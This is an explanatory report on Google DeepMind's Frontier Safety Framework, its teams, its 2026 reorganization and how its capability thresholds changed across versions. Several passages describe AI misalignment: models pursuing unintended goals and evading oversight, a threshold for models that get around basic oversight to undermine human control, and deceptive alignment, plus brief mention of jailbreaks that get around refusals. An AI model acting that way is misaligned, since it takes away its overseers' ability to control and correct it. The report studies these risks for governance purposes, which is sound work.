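# Google DeepMind's frontier safety teams and how they administer the Frontier Safety Framework

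## The Frontier Safety Framework and its basic terms

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It develops Gemini, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is the laboratory's policy for detecting and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone build a chemical weapon or undermine human control over itself. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 in May 2024 and the current version, 3.1, in April 2026.

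Gemini already reaches people who never open a chatbot. The same model family writes advertising copy and answers questions in Google Search, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The newest generation is Gemini 4, and in September 2026 Kavukcuoglu presented its first model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defense in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google withheld Argon from the general public at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Cyber defense skills can also be misused, because a model that can find the weak point in a hospital's network for the hospital's engineers can find it for an extortionist too.

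Much of the safety work on a chatbot concerns its everyday output, such as insults or bad medical advice. Testers send it prompts and count the bad replies. A dangerous capability test measures what the model can do for a person who tries hard to get help from it. Refusal counts alone cannot measure how much harm a model could contribute to, because a model may refuse every question about poison gas and still have the relevant knowledge. A user can get that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, or a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove the safety training.

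The FSF covers only severe harms, and Google handles everyday harms through other policies under its AI Principles. Some of this work is done outside Google DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google has been moving a 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division.

### From a threat to a decision

The framework uses its own terms, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a small group with modest funds and no trained chemist wants to release a toxic gas in a crowded station.

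Google DeepMind staff work backward from a potential harm by writing a threat scenario, which describes the attackers and the obstacles to a successful attack. For example, a hypothetical group planning a gas attack has to choose a chemical, obtain the ingredients, make the gas without poisoning itself, and release it. In this example, the group would fail at making the gas without help.

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each CCL by identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to play its role in a scenario leading to such harm. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected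 harm "at severe scale."

In that definition, uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so the comparison is between the group with Gemini and the same group with textbooks and a search engine. If Google DeepMind had chosen rival chatbots as the baseline, a Gemini model no better than its competitors would show no uplift, however much it helped the attackers. Expected harm is harm multiplied by its probability. If the attack would kill 500 people, and the model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent, the additional expected harm is 0.02 × 500, or 10 deaths. The framework gives no figure for "severe" in deaths, money or anything else, so it is impossible to tell from it whether 10 deaths would count.

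Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A model might reach the TCL but stay below the CCL if it could help the group injure a few people in one train car but not fill a station with gas. So far there are only two TCLs, one for CBRN and one for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), and none for cyberattack or manipulation.

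Models also improve between rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. In the gas example, a model might trigger the alert if it guides the group through most of the steps but still makes errors that would ruin the attempt. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) called the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL a safety buffer.

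When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company must draw up a response plan. This usually means adding safeguards, but it can also mean moving the threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable. Moving the threshold is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change its own warning level after a model has reached it. An outsider would need to see the company's reasoning to know whether the change was justified.

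Google DeepMind assesses a model with early warning evaluations, which are tests of a dangerous capability that its staff build from a specific threat scenario. Nobody can run the real attack, so the tests use substitutes. For the gas plot, a test might be a set of expert-written questions on the step where amateurs fail, or a trial in which some volunteers plan with the model and others without it. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the model's best performance. They can give it tools and more computing time, or wrap it in software that lets it work in stages (scaffolding). A low score is weak evidence of safety if the testers made little effort, because a determined attacker may try harder.

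The critical capability assessment is the full review of a model against the thresholds. It centers on early warning evaluations, and Google DeepMind can add outside tests and lessons from models already in use. The company carries out this assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. It uses "frontier model" to mean one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of other Google models.

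Everything so far concerns inherent risk, the danger a model poses without any mitigations. There are two kinds of mitigations. Security mitigations make it harder to steal or tamper with the model's weights. Deployment mitigations, which the gas plotters would encounter first, make it harder to misuse the model once it is available. Google DeepMind can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious conversations, close accounts, or ask users to prove who they are.

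Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place, and judgments about it are the hardest to check. The company weighs how well the safeguards held up in testing, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. It also considers what other companies already offer, which the baseline for uplift leaves out. If a rival's public model would help the group just as much and has weaker safeguards, releasing Gemini adds little danger because the group could use the rival's model instead. This argument is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related problem in the framework, writing that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organizations adopt them.

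For a model that has reached a CCL, the company must also produce a safety case, which is a written argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks are now acceptably low. In the gas example, the company might argue that the model refuses nearly all requests of this kind, that professional testers rarely got past the refusals, and that monitoring would probably catch a group that kept trying, so the release makes an attack only negligibly more likely. Any of these claims could be wrong, and reviewers can challenge each one separately. A model that has reached only a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

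Once a model passes a CCL, Google DeepMind has to show that its safeguards are good enough, but it may still sell the model. Rijo calls the CCLs "red lines," which is a little too strong.

### Misuse, and risks from the models themselves

The gas plot is an example of misuse, the first of the framework's two families of risk, in which a person does harm with a model's help. Misuse has three domains: CBRN, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns models so persuasive that someone could use them to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind calls its work on manipulation exploratory and expects that it may change the threshold substantially.

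The second family of risks, "machine learning R&D and misalignment," covers two concerns that can arise without anyone intending harm. One is that models may take over so much of the work of building better AI that progress outruns society's ability to manage it. The other is that a model may pursue goals its developers never intended and evade their oversight. The two belong together because, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) note in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, companies are likely to build such models into their own AI development, where a model acting without direction could do a great deal of damage.

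People who might misuse a model to make chemical weapons are outside Google, so for misuse the deployment safeguards have to be adequate only when a model is released to outsiders. A misaligned research model could do harm even if it is used only inside the company. For the second family, the framework therefore also covers high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to build Google's security infrastructure or to automate AI research. Attackers may work harder than testers to extract chemical knowledge, but Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use the speed of its own research as evidence. The company also has to study a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when left to act, as well as what it is able to do.

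Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the same division, with one part on misuse and another on what it calls loss of control.

### Where the framework came from

Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on July 21, 2023, before Google DeepMind published the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies pledged to test AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks including those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the testing pledge covers "all major public releases of new models within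 scope."

The reporting pledge has mattered most in later disputes. Its detailed wording appears in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the second group of companies, which joined that September. Those companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities, for "all new significant model public releases within scope." GovAI's policy analysis *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open how much force such promises would have without legislation.

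Over the following months, the promises became written policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed that developers write down in advance which capabilities would require which protections, and the first company policy of this kind appeared in September 2023. Before its AI Safety Summit that November, the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Google DeepMind among the six that did.

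Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described it as exploratory, placed the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models," and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. A second AI summit opened in Seoul the next week, and *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, speculated that the company might have rushed the document out to have something ready. The post also passed on secondhand word that the safety team had better and more detailed plans.

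On May 21, sixteen companies including Google signed a more demanding text in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check how close its models were to them. If no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." They also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share details they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments.

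Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework:

- Version 1.0: May 17, 2024
- Version 2.0: February 4, 2025
- Version 3.0: September 22, 2025
- Version 3.1: April 17, 2026

Such policies are now common and no longer purely voluntary. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published one. California's Senate Bill 53, which the paper also quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

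Teams of researchers build tests, run them on a new Gemini model, and compare the results with the framework's thresholds. Their findings then go for review to what the framework calls "the appropriate governance function," a body it does not name. Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a threshold to the public only if this body decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, Google DeepMind publishes two kinds of document. A model card briefly describes how the company built and tested a model and what the model's limits are. An FSF report, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), is longer and gives the model's results against the framework's thresholds.

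## The teams that build and run the tests

Google DeepMind splits its testing between teams. Safety researchers inside the laboratory test Gemini for risks of cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. A responsibility team handles most of the testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In August 2026, Google decided to move that team out of the laboratory. Google publishes no organization chart of this work, so this account relies on staff posts, job advertisements, company memos and press reports.

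### The Frontier Safety group

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan gave the fullest insider account in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (October 2024). They described their team as the company's main one for technical work on existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) One half of the team, AGI Alignment, studied how to make future models do what people intend. The other half, Frontier Safety, worked on the Frontier Safety Framework and developed and ran the dangerous capability evaluations.

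The two halves together had 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted. That range excludes staff who worked on the safety of current products. The whole team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 up to October, so it nearly doubled in under two years, though the growth figures rest on one rather arbitrary way of counting. At those rates, it had perhaps 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. Google has given no comparable figure for 2026.

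Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, was the team's executive sponsor. Dragan also headed the larger AI Safety and Alignment organization, which included Gemini Safety, the group that handles safety training for the current models. She therefore oversaw both the people who tested Gemini for dangerous abilities and the people who trained it to behave safely.

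The framework covers all of Google, which uses Gemini in many products, and Shah and colleagues were somewhat proud that their "small team" had led the strategy for the whole company. They conceded that critics were right that version 1.0 contained no firm commitments, but replied that what mattered was whether the work got done. They judged their own tests of Gemini 1.5 good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They published the results, but the same group had helped write the policy, built and run the tests, and decided that the tests were sufficient.

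Mary Phuong, a researcher on the evaluations, was more critical of them in a staff talk that July. The team regularly tested new Gemini models and tracked the scores, but Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, called the link between the tests and the threats they represented "very rough." She also said that a few weeks of deliberate effort to improve the models' performance had raised scores by about another 30 percent. Staffing therefore affects the results, because a team without time for this work will make the same model look less capable. The talk is good evidence about the work, since Phuong was describing what she and her colleagues did, but it is weak evidence of who does it two years later.

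The group's boundaries were already unclear in 2024. Around that time, Google DeepMind was also recruiting for a "Frontier Safety and Governance Team," which evaluated dangerous capabilities, helped build the framework, and worked with the laboratory's policy, safety and responsibility teams. This may have been the same group under another name, or one that overlapped with it.

### How the work divides in 2026

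Frontier Safety now has at least three parts. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to the laboratory's safety work, lists them as Risk Assessment, Mitigations and Loss of Control, and the company uses the same names in its job advertisements. These advertisements are fairly strong evidence of what a team is for, because applicants and managers both have to rely on them, but they are poor evidence of its size and cannot show whether anyone got the job.

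The Risk Assessment team is the closest equivalent to the testing team of 2024. It is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team and is responsible for the evaluations, the threat models and the framework, according to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*. In July 2026 the company was looking for an engineer to find new ways to measure risk before and after safeguards. Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026) lists loss of control, AI research and development, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation as the areas covered. It does not list CBRN, which is consistent with other evidence that a different team handles it. The engineer would also have to choose what to work on within "pragmatic constraints of compute and time," so the team cannot run every test it would like.

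The Loss of Control group works on models that might act against their operators. It tests models' alignment and studies ways to contain a model that cannot be trusted. Google was hiring for the group separately by June 15, 2026, when it posted *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026).

The Mitigations team sits separately, inside Gemini Safety. Its staff build the deployment safeguards, from refusal training to account bans. Google DeepMind says the team covers cybersecurity, manipulation, CBRN and conventional explosives. Google's job listing, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind*, tells applicants that they will be "accountable for the safety and behavior" of the latest Gemini models, and that the goal is to "de-risk" launches. These engineers succeed when a model is safe enough to launch, while risk assessors may do their job equally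 well whether or not they find it safe enough.

Another 2026 advertisement describes the post that ties these groups together. In Google's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*, the company sought someone to lead a team of researchers who would:

- write updates to the framework and help define its thresholds
- model how much harm Gemini could do without safeguards
- assess whether the safeguards are adequate for further development and release
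- represent the risk assessment program when the company decides on launches
- write the safety reports that Google publishes

There is a good case for giving all this work to one team, because the people who set a threshold know best what a borderline result means. But the same few people can then set the threshold, judge whether a model that crosses it is safe, and write the only account of that judgment the public will read. Others make the final decision on release, and the company may divide the tasks within the team in ways outsiders can't see.

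### The subject experts

Google DeepMind has hired scientists into a team called Responsible Development & Innovation (ReDI) because an AI researcher is unlikely to know, for example, which step in making a nerve agent stops amateurs. Google DeepMind's job listing *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* compares the job to writing exams for students, with AI models as the students. The nuclear engineer writes questions and scenarios, runs the tests, tries to get the model's best performance, and explains the results to the people who decide on releases. Suitable applicants include physicists who have worked in weapons laboratories. The engineer works with specialists in chemistry, biology and nuclear physics, along with software engineers and "CBRN strategists."

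The chemist's job is similar. Google DeepMind's job listing, *Chemist*, describes it as "pivotal" in deciding when and how the company releases its most advanced systems, though that may be a recruiter's exaggeration. Both posts were temporary, lasting 12 months for the chemist and two years for the nuclear engineer. Short contracts make it easier to borrow rare experts from universities and government laboratories, but the person who designed a test may have left by the time the company needs to know whether a new model's score is comparable with an earlier model's.

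Google DeepMind has also recruited biosecurity researchers for its Science unit, where they assess how someone might misuse AI models built for biological research. They specialize in subjects such as virology and protein structure, and they work more on scientific tools than on Gemini.

### Who signs the announcements

Dragan, Helen King and Dafoe vouched publicly for the framework when they signed the May 2024 post introducing version 1.0. King was the vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, and she co-chaired one of the councils that review the laboratory's work. Legg led another, the AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). King and Dragan signed again for version 3.0 in September 2025, this time with Four Flynn, a security executive, instead of Dafoe, whose specialty is governance.

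The next change came on October 13, 2026, when Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, a computer security researcher, signed the safety post for Gemini 4 Argon, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Dragan is the only person to have signed all three posts. Nobody from the responsibility team signed the last one, which appeared about six weeks after news broke that the team was leaving. The evidence connecting the missing signature to the team's departure is thin, because the earlier posts introduced a policy while the last one presented a single model, and a byline does not show who wrote the text or who reports to whom.

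Author lists on research papers are better evidence of who did the work, and Phuong is listed first on the team's main paper about dangerous capability tests. The lists are less useful for showing how the company is organized, because Shah and colleagues collaborate widely with other Google teams, outside researchers and students, and because authors change jobs.

### Do the testers answer to the people who ship Gemini?

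Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety staff and Gemini developers both work under Koray Kavukcuoglu. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put him in charge of the laboratory on August 5, 2026. Google's memo *The next chapter of our AI momentum* gives him responsibility for developing the Gemini models, for frontier research, and for the Gemini app and developer teams. He presented Gemini 4 Argon publicly in September. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, but Google has not made public how many managers there are between Dragan and Kavukcuoglu, or whether a tester with bad news can go around them.

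The previous arrangement had the same weakness, because Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory, was its chief executive while it both built and tested Gemini. In August he became chair, with what a Google spokesperson called an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three engineers at the laboratory told Fortune (2026) anonymously that they saw power shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." They were discussing the laboratory's independence from Google in general, not the safety tests.

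The change for the CBRN testers was bigger. Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal, who saw an internal email, reported that the AI responsibility team was moving to global affairs. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) says this team runs the CBRN tests on Google's models and also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the wider reorganization to early September. The ReDI scientists are probably part of the team. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, CBRN* places the same kind of testing under "AI Responsibility," though the company has not publicly said that ReDI and AI Responsibility are the same team.

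The Frontier Safety team will apparently stay in DeepMind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the teams for model behavior, privacy and security will remain there, and that the departing responsibility team will keep its access to DeepMind's computers. The article is an automated summary with no named sources, so it deserves less weight than the other reports.

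### Access and independence

Pichai made the case for keeping testers close to developers in April 2024, when Google was moving its Responsible AI teams from its Research division into Google DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google moved some other responsibility staff to a central Trust and Safety team at about the same time. Being close to developers helps because testers need to know what the developers are planning. Suppose Gemini's developers plan to let the model order laboratory supplies online. A chemist who hears about this during planning can write a test for it, while one who hears shortly before launch may have time only to rerun the old questions.

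Two years later, some members of the responsibility team made much the same argument against leaving. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they feared they would no longer know what the Gemini developers were doing, and so would be unable to ask the right research questions. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, and Google refused. If the team keeps its access to the computers, that would address only part of this worry, since testers can have plenty of computing time and still not know which new feature needs testing.

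The same staff also argued that the move would make them less independent. Global affairs handles Google's lobbying and public policy. It has to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon makes that job harder. Even without altering a test result, a manager there might prefer a narrower study or a gentler summary. Google, which in 2024 had wanted these teams close to the models, denied that the change would harm its safety work. It told the Journal that by bringing its responsibility teams closer together, it was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products."

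But the move also takes the CBRN testers out from under Kavukcuoglu, which ought to make them more independent of the people who build and sell Gemini. Google did not make this argument in its reported statement, and the staff who objected evidently did not think the added independence justified the move. They may well be right. Developers who want to launch and lobbyists who want good news both have reasons to dislike an alarming result, but the developers at least have information that the testers need. Frontier Safety, by contrast, keeps its access but reports up to the executive responsible for Gemini.

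Access to powerful people does not guarantee influence over them either. Alex Turner worked on the AGI safety team until he resigned over Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he opposed the deal internally, made his case over lunch to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and proposed a framework that was never evaluated. Google signed the deal, and Turner concluded that powerful people and institutions had "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure." His dispute was about a military contract, and a failed safety test might get a better hearing because the company has a written procedure for it. The responsibility staff were warning about what could happen after the move, and press reports of their objections describe no case in which a manager had changed or buried a test result.

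## How the capability thresholds are defined and revised

Every version of the Frontier Safety Framework has had seven thresholds, but the set has changed. Each is defined in only a sentence or two, so a small change in wording can change what the company has to do before a release.

### From an attack to a threshold

To find the minimal set of capabilities that defines a CCL, staff first list the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind has explained this most fully for cyberattacks. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and state espionage. Researchers split each attack into seven phases: scouting the target, building the malicious software, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing the software, controlling it remotely, and doing the damage.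 One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and the researchers then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably take over.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack that shuts down a chain of hospitals costs $1 million. The attackers spend $300,000 on building the software, $350,000 on exploiting flaws in the hospitals' systems, and $350,000 on the other five phases. A model that scouts targets and writes phishing emails might save them $150,000, which would hardly change who can afford the attack. A model that does 80 percent of the work in the two expensive phases would save $520,000. If halving the price would bring the attack within reach of many more gangs, the minimal set for this path is building the software and exploiting flaws.

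The answer also depends on how large a saving the threshold requires. In version 2.0 of the framework, the company required a tenfold cut in cost for one of its cyber thresholds. In the hospital example, the attack would still cost $350,000 even if a model did both expensive phases for free, so a model would need to be good at almost the whole attack to reach that threshold.

For the other domains, the method depends more on judgment. CBRN staff use public literature, case studies and expert surveys, but the company calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because historical data is scarce. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to focus on. For manipulation, it counts only harmful outcomes, such as financial loss or damage to democracy, and excludes the harm of being manipulated itself. For automated AI research, it did not try to calculate downstream harm, and set the thresholds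 where its researchers judged "in a holistic sense" that stronger safeguards would be needed.

### The thresholds now in force

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains five CCLs and two TCLs. "ML R&D" is short for machine learning research and development.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | It gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
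| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | It gives enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale as a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
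| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | It gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | None specified |
| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | It can find out enough about its own deployment, and get around basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |

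A TCL marks a danger that the company thinks is worth managing even if the model never becomes more capable, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a CCL is near.

The two CBRN thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe," and the company has not explained where one ends and the other begins. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review by a staff member at GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, makes the same criticism and also calls the stealth threshold "notably vague." The words "cannot rule out" in that threshold put the burden of proof on the company, but as the reviewer noted, it isn't clear which tests would settle the matter. The automation threshold is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean a single team somewhere at Google or whichever team one picks, and a model would probably meet the first standard well before the second.

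The security levels come from RAND, an American research institute, which grades protection for model weights from 1 to 5 by the kind of thief it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop organized crime groups and insiders, Level 4 routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 the operations those states care about most. Google DeepMind has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its list of measures, so two companies could both aim for Level 3 and protect their models differently.

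Google created Level 2+ by adding protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals to Level 2, such as background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, so Level 2+ moves toward Level 3, though Google doesn't commit to reaching it. At Level 3, Google DeepMind would add measures to prevent anyone acting alone from accessing the weights. At Level 4, it would also isolate the weights and harden its data centers.

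The company recommends the most security for models that could speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build a stronger one. A thief who stole a fully automated researcher and had enough computing power might soon have abilities well beyond all the other thresholds. For cyberattack models, the company argues that AI will also help defenders, so higher security is probably not worth the lost innovation. It concedes that well-resourced states might want such a model, but Level 2+ security is not designed to keep them out.

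### What changed from version to version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. The autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 1.0 also had a security scale from 0 to 4, but the company had not yet decided which level each threshold required.

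Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) switched to RAND's security levels and recommended one for every misuse threshold. It also widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and added two thresholds for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The company removed the autonomy threshold, explaining that the new deceptive alignment section covered most of the advanced risk and that misuse of an autonomous model would not call for heightened deployment safeguards.

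Another threshold, in version 1.0, covered models that could help a trained expert develop a *novel* biological threat, which the company said could lead to an attack or accident of exceptional magnitude. Version 2.0 removed it and had a single CBRN threshold, for help to "a low-resourced actor." That wording may not cover help to a skilled virologist with a well-equipped laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, did not mention the change.

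Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation and rewrote the misuse thresholds around expected harm. It dropped a threshold for models that could drastically cut the cost of attacking organizations with weak computer security, such as by automating the attacks. It also no longer treated automated AI research purely as a form of misuse. It kept the misalignment thresholds but now labeled them "illustrative only" and included no rules for accepting the risk.

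In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with ML R&D, introduced the TCLs, and raised the recommended security for misuse CCLs from Level 2 to Level 2+. The first of the old misalignment thresholds became the stealth TCL, with almost the same wording. It is now a tracked level rather than a critical one, but it has more practical effect because a model that reaches it now needs periodic risk assessments. The second threshold, for a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its reasoning, has no direct successor. Google DeepMind now uses the two AI research CCLs to mark where misalignment could become severe.

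The company also softened its language on pausing deployment or development. In version 1.0, it wrote that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one, though a model at a CCL still needs internal approval before external release.

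### Are the thresholds harder to reach than they were?

The biological threshold has been in the framework from the start, so it is the easiest to follow through the revisions.

| Version | Whom the model helps | What it helps with | What result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | A non-expert | Developing known biological threats | More ability to cause severe harm than by other means |
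| 2.0 (February 2025) | A low-resourced actor | Scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Google's reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, with a new TCL below it |

Parts of the new wording make the threshold easier to reach. Since version 2.0, a model can reach it by helping with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and since version 3.0, help to moderately funded groups also counts.

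The switch from ability to expected harm could make the framework stricter about rare catastrophes and more lenient about smaller attacks. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack that would kill 200 people from 1 percent to 5 percent. That fivefold increase in ability looks substantial under version 2.0. But the expected toll of an attempt has risen by only 0.04 × 200, or 8 deaths, and if someone tries this once in ten years, that is less than one death a year. The company could decide that this is not "severe scale." Now suppose another model raises the chance of releasing a virus that would kill 10 million people from 0.1 percent to 0.11 percent. Ability has barely changed, but the expected toll of an attempt has risen by 1,000 deaths.

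Google DeepMind argues that the old thresholds measured the wrong thing. It had written in version 2.0 that it chose them to be "conservative" and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. After the rewrite, it described the framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm." Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. The argument has considerable merit. A model might explain a laboratory procedure perfectly to someone who could never get the ingredients or carry out the steps, and that would not meet a threshold based on expected harm.

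The first results suggest that the CBRN alert threshold became harder to reach in practice under version 3.0. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it in August 2025 under version 2.0, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). That November, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0, although it did better than Deep Think on one published set of biology questions. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold under version 3.0.

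The cyber threshold also became stricter in one way and vaguer in another. In version 2.0, the company measured a model's help against what attackers could do with the AI tools of 2024. From version 3.0, it measured that help against a world without generative AI, which makes any given model look more dangerous. But the company also replaced the criterion of a tenfold cost reduction with "sufficient uplift," and nobody outside the company can tell how much is sufficient.

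The AI research thresholds no longer include numbers either. In version 1.0 the company gave the example of a model that could make algorithmic progress three times as fast. Version 2.0 specified double the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and version 3.0 has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates." A model reached the version 2.0 threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, but now it must already have been used that way. The company can still set an alert threshold to get some warning, but the CCL now describes an acceleration that has already happened. The cost requirement for the automation threshold became easier to meet. In version 1.0 a model had to do the work for a fraction of what human labor costs, and now roughly the same cost is enough.

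*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tries to count such changes across the whole framework, including its rules on security and governance. It compares successive versions commitment by commitment and checks whether each developer told readers what had changed.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 8 of 32 |
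| 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 of 27 |

Zhu cites the loss of the "2x" figure as an example of a weakened commitment, though Google DeepMind announced that revision as a sharpening. Zhu's tallies need some care because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded independently. Zhu also counted changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as weakenings, and gave minor and major edits equal weight. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. But the difference between the two revisions is large and fits the texts. The company loosened more than it tightened in September 2025, and tightened more than it loosened in April 2026. It also explained the April 2026 changes better, by listing them in the document.

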